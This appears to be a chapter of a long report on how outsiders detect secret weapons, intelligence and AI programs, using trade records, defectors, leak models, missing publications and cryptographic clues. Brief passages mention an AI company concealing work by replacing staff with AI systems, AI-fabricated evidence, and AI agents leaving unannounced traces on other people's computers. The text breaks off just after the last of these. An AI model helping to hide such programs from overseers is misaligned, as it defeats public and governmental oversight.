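Most of the items a weapons program buys are also bought for other purposes. Early this century, American analysts noticed Libya buying equipment that could serve a biological weapons program and took this as a sign that the program was reviving. Inspectors later found that all the suspect sites they visited had legitimate civilian uses. One Libyan official said the program had never gone beyond planning, while others denied working on an offensive program or would not discuss its purpose. The presidential commission considered the American suspicion unconfirmed. Analysts made a more famous mistake about aluminium tubes that Iraq had ordered.

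Searching trade records by computer makes false alarms a bigger problem, because nearly every record is innocent. A program that wrongly flagged one innocent record in a thousand would produce about 4,000 false alarms from four million records. In *Signals in the Noise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes how it and C4ADS searched more than four million records and found 50 new leads, few enough for people to check by hand. The United States later put at least ten entities identified during the wider project on an export-control list. Some of the leads were evidently good, but the listings do not show how many illicit traders the search missed.

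A combination of goods is usually stronger evidence than any one of them. Many factories buy vacuum pumps, but far fewer also buy the special steel for centrifuge rotors and the electronics that control rotor speed. A new trading company with no other business has little legitimate reason to buy all three. Unusual specifications also strengthen the evidence, such as the very stable voltage of the power supplies that Iraq ordered for Tarmiya.

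### When a program makes its own parts

In 2013 Joshua Pollack, a proliferation analyst, and Scott Kemp, a centrifuge expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that it was becoming harder to detect North Korea's centrifuge work by tracking its imports. They searched scientific journals, news reports and North Korean propaganda and, according to the Star Tribune, found signs that the country had learned, or was learning, to make vacuum pumps, magnetic bearings, rotor steel and other essentials for centrifuges. The Press Herald quoted Pollack as saying that if North Korea was not importing such things, "then we can't catch them in the act".

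The Institute for Science and International Security disputed this. DefenceTalk reported that the institute had learned that North Korea had recently imported restricted, computer-controlled machine tools from China. In *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, Pollack identifies machines in official photographs that could shape centrifuge rotors, but says he cannot be sure that they were doing so.

Both sides could be partly right. A country that makes its own rotors may still have to import the machine that shapes them, and investigators can try to trace that import. But one machine can make many rotors, so investigators have far fewer shipments to find. A customs search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of how many centrifuges the country has.

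AI chips are harder to make domestically. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. According to the paper, nobody could currently build a secret factory for the best AI chips. Huawei's chips come from known factories, but the output of those factories is not public, so outsiders trying to work out how many chips China has must estimate it as well as the number smuggled in.

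## Insiders, leaks and defectors

American analysts learned from purchase records what Libya had bought for its nuclear program, but not whether Libya's engineers could make the equipment work. Someone inside the program could have told them. An insider may also know what a program is for, which is the hardest thing to learn from instruments. A tank for growing bacteria looks the same whether its owner wants a vaccine or a weapon, but the person who runs it may know which. Insiders can be wrong about this too, because their managers may have told them the cover story.

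Testimony is also harder to calibrate than an instrument. By September 1949 the US Air Force knew that its first 111 radiation alerts had all been false alarms, but most defectors have no comparable track record, so nobody can work out their false-alarm rate. People can also adjust a story to suit the listener.

### What gives a report its weight

The likelihood ratio of a person's report depends mostly on the person's access, motive and independence from other sources, and on whether anyone can check the details.

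A source's access is how they came to know what they report. In March 1944 John Raper of the Cleveland Press published an article about Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where the United States was designing the atomic bomb. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints it. Local people told Raper that the laboratory had a beam that stopped car engines, and they often named drivers it had affected. When he asked whether the driver had told them, they always said they had heard it from a friend. Raper also heard a rumour of tremendous explosions, which was close to the truth, since the laboratory was testing explosives.

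Good access does not make a source reliable if the source has a reason to lie. Memoirs by KGB officers described an atomic spy at Los Alamos called Perseus. According to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019), Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Theodore Hall, a real spy who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, the former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) lists reasons a paid source might invent reports, such as losing access to real secrets, fearing dismissal or wanting more money. Other sources want asylum or a change of government, like the Iraqi known as Curveball, who made up a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. But a strong motive does not make a report false. Hall, a communist, offered his services to the Soviet Union at nineteen because he thought it should not face nuclear blackmail, and his information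 was good. It is more useful to ask what a source would gain from a false report than whether the source has a motive.

A second source helps only if it is independent. Suppose a program has a 1% prior probability of existing and two people each give a report with a likelihood ratio of 10. If their reports are independent, the probability rises to about 50%. If one person is repeating the other, it rises only to about 9%. Soviet intelligence received the design of the American plutonium bomb from two spies. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, having two sources reassured Soviet officials that the design was not an FBI trick, which mattered greatly to scientists who expected to be shot if the first test failed.

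Checking a report can also confirm less than it seems to. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who worked for the American Communist Party, told his friend Jack Childs that an engineer named Oscar Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Childs was an FBI informant, and a microphone in Needleman's office had confirmed his account of an earlier conversation. The recording showed that Childs repeated things accurately, but Needleman could still have been wrong about Seborer. Needleman's claim to have been the go-between and Seborer's army service at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 were better evidence that the story was true.

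### Grimes's model

People often dismiss the idea of a large secret program by saying that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. He wanted to know whether, for example, NASA could have faked the moon landings and kept it quiet. His model assumes that each person in on a secret has the same small chance of exposing it each year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. If the number of people stays constant, the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is:

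**L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])**

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret and *p* is each person's yearly chance of exposing it. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a given year.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out: PRISM, a program in which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' data; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis without giving them effective treatment; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for *p*.

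| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate, to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, a secret known to 100 people has a 4% chance of coming out in a century, while one known to 100,000 people has an 81% chance of coming out within five years.

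Within days of the paper's publication in January 2016, readers found a mistake. Grimes had also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die, and in some of those curves the probability that the secret had already leaked fell over time. This is impossible, because a leak cannot be undone. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. The formula had wrongly applied the leak rate at the end of the period to the whole period.

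Grimes accepted the point the same day. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, published that March, adds up the changing rate over time instead:

**L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t) dt)**

where φ(t) is the value of the square bracket at time *t*. The results for a constant number of people did not change. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that this left only a textbook formula with a number taken from three cases. The journal's editor replied that nobody had applied the formula to conspiracies before and that three estimates were better than none. He suggested that future work could find more. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), however, Grimes used the same leak rate again.

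The corrected formula still uses the chance of at least one leak in a year where it should use the expected number of leaks. Because that chance can't exceed one, the calculated chance of a secret coming out in its first year never exceeds about 63%, however many people know it. Using the expected number raises the five-year figure for 100,000 people from 81% to 87%, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about *p*.

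### Problems with the leak rate

The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three of Grimes's secrets had come out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so the sample may make secrets look much more likely to leak than they are. If for every case like PRISM there were nine others of the same size that stayed secret for the same six years, the chance of exposure in that time would be 10% rather than 50%. A secret shared by 100,000 people would then have about a 25% chance of exposure in five years instead of 81%.

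Grimes admitted in the original paper that this bias was possible, but he thought his other assumptions more than made up for it, mainly because he had deliberately overestimated how many people knew. The 30,000 for PRISM is the entire staff of the NSA, and the 6,700 for Tuskegee is a modern figure for officers in the whole Public Health Service. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the leak rate would be 100 times higher. The bias makes the rate too high, the inflated headcounts make it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. The close agreement between the first two rates in the table is probably a coincidence, since both depend on rough headcounts.

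Hagen also objects that the Tuskegee study lasted 40 years. Grimes started counting in 1947, when in his view withholding penicillin made the study unethical, but the men had been deceived since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the rate to 2.6 per million and the five-year figure for 100,000 people to 68%. Hagen goes too far in treating the 40 years as proof that the model fails, because even at Grimes's original rate, a secret shared by 6,700 people has about a one in three chance of lasting that long. Tuskegee is also a strange example of a secret, because the researchers published their results in medical journals.

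The model also assumes people leak independently, but colleagues share loyalties, grievances and security rules. Suppose half of all programs are so disciplined that nobody ever leaks, and the other half leak at twice Grimes's rate. The average rate is the same, but the chance that a secret shared by 100,000 people comes out within five years drops from 81% to 47%. Adding people to a disciplined program adds little risk, and a first leak from a program with unhappy staff may encourage others.

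Compartments cause the model's largest errors. A program that divides its work so that each person sees only a small part can employ thousands of people, few of whom know anything worth leaking. For the moon landings, Grimes used NASA's peak workforce of 411,000, but Hagen suggests that perhaps a few hundred people would have needed to know about a hoax. With 300, the model gives only a 6% chance of exposure in 50 years. (Hagen concedes that there is a much better argument against the hoax, which is that Soviet astronomers tracked the flight and would have loved to expose a fake.) An analyst using the model therefore needs to estimate how many people understand the secret. An AI company could reduce that number further by having AI systems do the work of staff.

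### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War, is a good test of Grimes's formula because its staffing records survive. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that it employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944 and estimates that about half a million had worked on it by August 1945. Over three years, the formula gives a 70% chance of exposure for the peak workforce and 93% for the half million. The project nevertheless remained secret from the general public until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

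Compartmentalization explains much of this. The great majority of workers at the huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State did not know they were making material for a bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* quotes Bill Wilcox, who asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told, "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand workers at most, and many of them didn't know the goal either. If 2,000 people in the whole project knew, the formula gives a 2.4% chance of exposure in three years, so the project's secrecy from the public is no longer surprising.

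The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that the Manhattan Project's own history records more than 1,500 investigations of leaks, most of which were apparently accidental, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. In 1943, several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless, so even a mention of the right isotope did not always indicate a leak.

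Raper's newspaper article was more serious. It named Los Alamos and its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, and described how the work was divided so that no mechanic finished a whole piece. A foreign spy who knew some physics could have made a good guess at the project's purpose, but Raper's readers could not, because the article offered chemical weapons and the engine-stopping beam as possible explanations. Censors stopped Time magazine from following it up. Wellerstein thinks the project was lucky as well as careful. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites his view that people in Washington already treated the army's work on an atomic weapon as something of an open secret.

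The Manhattan Project's secrecy failed against Soviet intelligence. At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union: Hall, Seborer, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass. Spies across the project passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium design. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) repeats the claim that Stalin knew about the project long before Harry Truman, who learned of it only after he became president in April 1945.

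Four spies among about 2,000 people over two years is a rate of one per thousand people per year, roughly 250 times the rate Grimes used. They leaked only to the Soviet Union. A lack of newspaper reports therefore does not prove that no program exists, because a leak may go to a single government that has good reason to keep it secret.

The project's managers did not know how badly they had failed. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a 1944 internal history's claim that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. Until 1995, the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass. That year the American government named a third, Hall, when it released decoded Soviet cables. Klehr and Haynes identified Seborer in 2019, more than sixty years after Needleman had told Childs about him.

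### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of that work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up in the mid-1970s that officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, a senior manager there, later wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it had more than 30,000 employees. Grimes's formula gives a secret shared by that many people an 82% chance of being exposed within fifteen years, and a senior insider defected after about that long.

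Western agencies had photographed suspicious sites from above for years but could not tell from the pictures what the sites were for. Weapons work and vaccine production both need sealed laboratories, fermenters, freeze-dryers and animal houses. Biopreparat also did real civilian work, so some of the visible activity was innocent. A weapons plant may also have no large stockpile to photograph, because it can grow bacteria quickly when war looks likely. A photograph of such a site therefore has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

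In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Meselson and colleagues could not visit and map where the victims had been until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

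In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat's real purpose was to develop weapons and that its scientists were working on plague bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. He had excellent access, and investigators learned from him which places to visit and what equipment to look for.

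Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to let them check. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2009) describes the visit to four sites that followed in January 1991. In a steel test chamber, the visitors saw dents that looked like the effects of explosions. Their hosts said workmen had made them with hammers. The visitors left convinced that the program was offensive, though their hosts admitted nothing. Pasechnik had told them what the rooms were for, which made what they saw far stronger evidence than it would have been alone.

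Alibek had helped to organise the deception for that visit. He defected to the United States in 1992 and described the program, in which he had held a much higher position than Pasechnik. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had existed. The admission was especially good evidence because it embarrassed the state that made it. The three sources agreed on the main point, but they were not completely independent, because Alibek already knew what Pasechnik had revealed.

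Alibek was right about the program, but that did not make all his claims reliable. He also said that Russian scientists might have combined smallpox with Ebola. In *The Bioweaponeers* (1998), Richard Preston reports that an American army virologist dismissed this as fantasy. Alibek had run anthrax production himself, but he knew about the supposed hybrid virus largely at second hand. An analyst should rate each claim by how the source learned it, instead of giving the source a single score.

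### When nobody believes a true report

Truthful reports of a secret program often have little effect at first. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said publicly in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and William Binney also raised the alarm. Hagen recounts that their reports got some coverage but had little other effect until 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists the agency's own documents. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. At the FBI laboratory, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over several years. Grimes assumes in his model that the first leak ends a secret, but it did not do so in any of his own three cases.

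Some of this disbelief is reasonable. Secret programs are rare, and people make false accusations out of anger, confusion or a wish for attention. If a program has a 1% prior probability of existing, and a source's report is 10 times more likely if the program is real than if it isn't, the report raises the probability to only about 9%. An editor who decides against printing the story will usually be right. But if the source then produces a document that is 20 times more likely to exist if the program is real, the probability rises to about 67%.

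Documents help because they are usually harder to invent than a story and others can examine them without trusting whoever supplied them. A checkable detail also helps if a liar would probably have got it wrong. The photographs from inside Syria's reactor at al Kibar were convincing partly because the windows and holes in the walls matched satellite images. Correctly naming the director of a laboratory proves much less, since anyone can look it up.

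Documents are becoming weaker evidence, however. Mulligan warns that AI now lets a lone fabricator produce convincing photographs, videos and papers, which used to require an intelligence service's help. A language model can also keep an invented story consistent with a source's earlier reports, so consistency is also weaker evidence than it was. Analysts will have to rely more on details they can check independently, such as a delivery date that matches a customs record the source could not have seen.

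### Do protection and rewards bring better reports?

The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities as a result.

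American law offers a reward to people who expose fraud against the government, usually between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In one study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference suggests that money encourages people to come forward, but it doesn't show that more fraud came to light, because the study covers only frauds that somebody exposed. Health care may also differ from other industries in other ways.

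*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a better way to isolate the effect, based on court decisions that made the reward law more or less favourable to whistleblowers in different parts of the country. Where the law became more favourable, people filed more lawsuits, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If rewards had mainly attracted bad cases, that share should have fallen.

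There is less evidence that legal protection works on its own. Dyck and his colleagues found no rise in the share of frauds exposed by employees after a 2002 law strengthened their protection against retaliation. Reducing the financial cost of losing a job does seem to help. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers made more safety complaints when their states increased unemployment benefits.

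These results are only a rough guide to hidden technical programs. A fraud whistleblower is paid only after the government recovers money, so an invented story normally earns nothing, but an intelligence service that pays for each report gives its sources a reason to keep producing reports even if they are false. Rewards and protection from an employee's own government also offer little to someone whose government is running the secret program. At an AI company, keeping a powerful model for internal use may not break any law, and employees who take their concerns to a reporter can't claim a reward.

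## Missing papers and unexplained capabilities

Outsiders can sometimes learn of a program even if nobody inside it talks. Its scientists may stop publishing, or its owner may do something that makes sense only to someone who knows an unpublished result. Anyone can look at these traces, but noticing them takes some expertise, and they usually have innocent explanations too.

### Flyorov's letter

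In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through foreign scientific journals. According to a short biography, Scientific Russia's *Georgij Flerov*, he found that the articles on nuclear questions had disappeared and that the people who used to write them had published nothing new. He concluded that the West was secretly working on an atomic weapon and wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research.

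Flyorov was right that American physicists were holding back their papers on nuclear fission. They had begun doing so in 1940, at first by a voluntary agreement with journal editors.

His inference was sound partly because fission had been such a busy subject. When the Princeton physicist Louis Turner reviewed it in January 1940, he covered nearly a hundred papers, most of them from the previous year. If a field produces an average of *r* papers a month, the chance that none appear in *m* months through luck alone is roughly:

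**chance of no papers = e^(−r × m)**

At eight papers a month, the chance of three months with no papers is about one in 26 billion. At one paper every three months, the chance of six months with none is 14%, so a gap that long would mean very little.

The formula rules out luck but not other causes. By 1942 the United States was at war and many physicists had gone to work on radar, so the silence of particular authors was weak evidence of a bomb project. The disappearance of fission papers from journals that still printed other physics was stronger evidence. Suppose fission papers had a 90% chance of disappearing if there was a secret program and a 10% chance if there was not. The likelihood ratio is then 9, which would raise a 20% prior probability of a secret program to 69%.

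Flyorov also had a personal reason to notice the gap. According to the Nuclear Museum, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own. No American response appeared. A bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, suggests Stalin's August 1939 pact with Hitler as another reason for the lack of response. The pact might explain why Americans ignored a Soviet paper, but not why they stopped publishing their own work on fission.

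The missing papers could not show how large the Western program was or how far it had got. Moscow also had earlier evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported a British and American effort shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, and it is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter contributed to that decision. He had reached his conclusion in a library, without seeing the spies' reports, so the two sources supported each other.

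### When missing papers mislead

An analyst who watches many small fields will find some publication gaps that arose by chance. If each of 1,000 research topics has a 14% chance of producing no papers for half a year, about 140 will have such a gap, and some of these will look suspicious. Flyorov avoided this problem because he already knew which subject mattered and who worked on it.

The reader also needs the journals. War interrupts deliveries, and an issue that never arrived is not evidence that fission papers have stopped appearing.

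Secrecy may also be normal in a field for commercial reasons. In 2020, OpenAI described in detail how it built its GPT-3 language model, but in 2023 it withheld the size and training method of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. When most leading AI companies keep their methods private, a researcher who joins one and stops publishing is behaving like most of the other staff, so the silence is about as likely without a hidden program as with one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

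A government that knows about Flyorov can also let its scientists keep publishing harmless papers. This is harder than it sounds because somebody has to write them, but even occasional papers would make the gap in publication much less obvious.

### The tables in the DES cipher

In the 1970s the American government wanted a public standard for encrypting sensitive but unclassified data. IBM designed a cipher and worked on it with the NSA, and it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

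Outsiders distrusted the cipher for two reasons. Its key, the secret number needed to read a message, had only 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. And neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the designers had chosen the S-boxes, eight small tables at the centre of the cipher. In 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford University found patterns in the tables and worried that the patterns might be a deliberate weakness.

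Nobody needed secret knowledge to explain the short key. Hellman and Whitfield Diffie estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in a day, and the NSA could afford one. The tables remained a puzzle until 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. It works like this:

1. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a few known bits and obtains the encrypted version of each, under the same unknown key.
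2. The cipher scrambles each message in 16 rounds. In every round it mixes in part of the key, which leaves the difference between the two messages unchanged, and then passes the result through the tables, which alter the difference.
3. A table turns some differences into others more often than chance would suggest. The attacker links these likely changes into a pattern that runs through most of the rounds.
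4. When a pair of messages follows the whole pattern, its encrypted versions give away part of the key. The attacker tries pairs until enough of them do.

The best pattern for DES survives two rounds about once in 234 attempts, and Biham and Shamir's attack on the full cipher needs that to happen six times in a row:

**(1 / 234)⁶ ≈ 1 in 164 trillion**

An attacker would therefore need more than 100 trillion chosen messages, which is hardly practical. If the tables had let the pattern survive once in 20 attempts, about 64 million pairs would have been enough. Biham and Shamir found that random tables would have made the cipher far weaker, and that even small changes to the real ones could do the same.

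Tables that resist the attack so well are very unlikely to arise by accident, so the designers must have known about the attack some fifteen years before it was published. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, confirmed in 1994 that IBM's team had known about it by 1974 and designed the tables to withstand it. They kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack and the United States would have lost its lead. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped to strengthen the tables while pressing for a shorter key, though people at IBM have disagreed about how much of the design came from the NSA.

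The tables had been public since 1975, and they showed that somebody had chosen them by an unpublished rule. Until 1990, they were about as consistent with a hidden weakness as with a hidden strength, and many critics guessed wrong about which it was.

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs only about 9 trillion messages. The DES tables are not especially strong against it, so the designers had probably not thought of it.

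*A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes a similar episode. In 1993 the NSA proposed a hash function, a method for reducing any file to a short fingerprint. Two years later the agency changed it slightly without explaining why. About a decade after that, outside researchers found a fast attack on the original version that did not work on the revised one. Koblitz and Menezes think the NSA had probably found the attack first.

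### A forged certificate in Flame

In May 2012 security researchers announced that they had discovered Flame, a large spying program that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It could pass as a genuine Windows update because it carried a forged certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft.

The forgery exploited a weakness in MD5, an old hash function. A digital signature is applied to a file's fingerprint, not to the whole file. If someone can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the first will also be valid for the second. Academics had already shown that this was possible with MD5, and in 2008 a team including the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens had used it to forge a certificate. The forgery alone was therefore not evidence of an unknown capability.

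Stevens then examined the Flame certificate. To make a collision, an attacker adds blocks of calculated data to both files, and these blocks contain a mathematical pattern that depends on the attacker's method. Stevens had developed a way to reconstruct this pattern from one file alone. In June 2012 he reported that the pattern in the Flame certificate did not match any published attack, which meant that whoever forged the certificate had developed a new variant.

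This was good evidence of a separate research program, because Stevens had already released software for the published attack and an ordinary criminal would have had little reason to invent another. The evidence could not show who ran the program. Later that month the Washington Post, citing unnamed Western officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together.

The certificate dated from February 2010, so the owner had used the secret method for about two years before anyone outside noticed. Outsiders had lacked the mathematics to interpret the evidence they had about DES, but they already knew most of the mathematics behind Flame and needed a copy of the file.

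### A discovery that left almost no trace

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson each found a practical method, Cocks in 1973 and Williamson in 1974. Researchers in the United States independently discovered both methods, publishing Williamson's in 1976 and announcing Cocks's in 1977. Cocks's method is now known as RSA, after the three researchers who announced it. These methods, called public-key cryptography, now protect much of the internet. GCHQ did not publicly reveal its part until December 1997.

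Outsiders had almost nothing to notice. The work required only a few mathematicians and some paper. No earlier papers on the subject existed, so none could go missing. GCHQ did not use the methods, partly because computers of the time were too slow, so there was no product like DES or Flame to examine. Diffie, one of the American inventors, heard a rumour and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis would say very little.

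An observer in 1975 who saw no sign that a government had public-key cryptography should have stayed almost exactly as uncertain as before about whether it did. Seeing no sign of an unpublished mathematical attack is equally uninformative if its owner uses it only to read other people's messages. The attack leaves a trace outside only if the owner visibly acts on it, for instance by changing the advice it gives its own side.

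### Why did the NSA change its advice in 2015?

The NSA had promoted elliptic curves, a newer kind of public-key cryptography, for about twenty years. In August 2015 it advised organisations still using older methods to avoid spending much money on switching to elliptic curves, and to prepare instead for methods that a quantum computer could not break. A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, but nobody was close to having one. The NSA also dropped the widely used curve P-256 from its recommended list and kept the larger P-384.

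The change led to much speculation that the agency knew something. Koblitz and Menezes, two mathematicians who work on elliptic curves, went through the possible explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA can break elliptic curves | It dropped P-256 | Edward Snowden's leaked documents show no such lead, and outsiders had failed for thirty years |
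| It can break RSA | It still allowed 3,072-bit RSA, which is weaker on paper than P-384 | None directly, but the idea is speculative |
| It can break the new quantum-resistant methods | They are complicated, and people have broken earlier versions | Russia and China would soon find the same weaknesses |
| It expects a quantum computer soon | It cited progress in the field | Its quantum work was part of a program costing only $79.7 million |
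| It wanted slow government agencies to save their money (an NSA official's explanation) | Some agencies had been slow to switch | It addressed the advice to everybody, including companies |
| It thinks RSA will resist quantum computers for longer | RSA keys are much longer | The extra time would probably be too short to matter |
| It wanted Russia and China to waste money on quantum computers | A similar strategy in the Cold War | None directly, but the idea is speculative |
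| It wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after a scandal | It did not consult the government's standards agency or many of its own experts | None directly |

The scandal concerned a random-number generator based on elliptic curves. Documents leaked by Snowden indicated that the NSA had put a back door in it that only someone who knew a secret number could use. Koblitz and Menezes argue that this suited the agency much better than a general weakness in elliptic curves would, because foreign mathematicians might discover such a weakness and use it against Americans, but could not discover the secret number by being clever.

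The missing P-256 is the most interesting technical clue. The best published attack on an ordinary elliptic curve takes about the square root of *n* steps, where *n* is the number of possible keys. That is 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256, which is far out of reach. Suppose the NSA had an attack that took only the cube root of *n*:

**P-256: 2^(256/3) ≈ 2⁸⁵ steps; P-384: 2^(384/3) = 2¹²⁸ steps**

A cube-root attack would make P-384 exactly as strong as people had believed P-256 to be, so an agency with such an attack would have had a good reason to drop the smaller curve. Researchers had published one in 2013, but it needed an impossibly large calculation in advance, about 2¹⁷¹ steps for P-256. Koblitz and Menezes think it conceivable that the NSA had found a better version. They also note that an agency planning several decades ahead might drop P-256 merely because computers and known attacks keep improving.

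They seem most sympathetic to the political explanation, mainly because the NSA consulted so few experts. That is reasonable, although hasty consultation would also fit a secret that few people were cleared to know. Their argument that outsiders would have found any weakness by now is less convincing, because the designers of DES stayed ahead of outsiders for about fifteen years, and an attack on elliptic curves could be harder to find.

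Still, the advice was weak evidence of a secret capability. The DES tables were specific enough to test once the attack was public, but a policy statement fits almost any motive. An agency that only expected the switch to take decades might have written much the same thing. The government's standards agency began a public search for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and issued the first standards in 2024.

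### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but they did not name the affected algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster move, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

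Two days earlier, the AI company Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new quantum-resistant standards. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the warning concerned a different discovery. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

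These statements are much better evidence than the 2015 advice, because officials in 2026 said outright that there had been a discovery and would be badly embarrassed if there had not, whereas in 2015 outsiders had to infer one from a change of policy. The British confirmation adds less than a second source normally would, since the information came from the Americans. Both governments also wanted organisations to stop delaying, which gave them another reason to sound urgent. The NCSC used the American advisory to press for action on its existing timetable. It kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, which fits Whitehouse's statement that there was no immediate threat.

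The discovery is therefore what Pozen calls a shallow secret, because people know it exists but not what it is. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use, but suggests that 3,072-bit RSA may do as a stopgap. Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies rely on 256-bit elliptic curves, so a reader might guess that somebody has found the attack that Koblitz and Menezes wondered about.

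The guidance does not say that anyone has broken or weakened the methods it lists, none of which were approved for these networks anyway. A routine reminder to remove unapproved software could have contained the same list, so the list is probably only weak evidence of a break or weakness, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

### AI agents that outsiders found first

An AI model that acts on other people's computers can leave records there. Twice in the summer of 2026, before OpenAI had said anything publicly, outsiders found such records left by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

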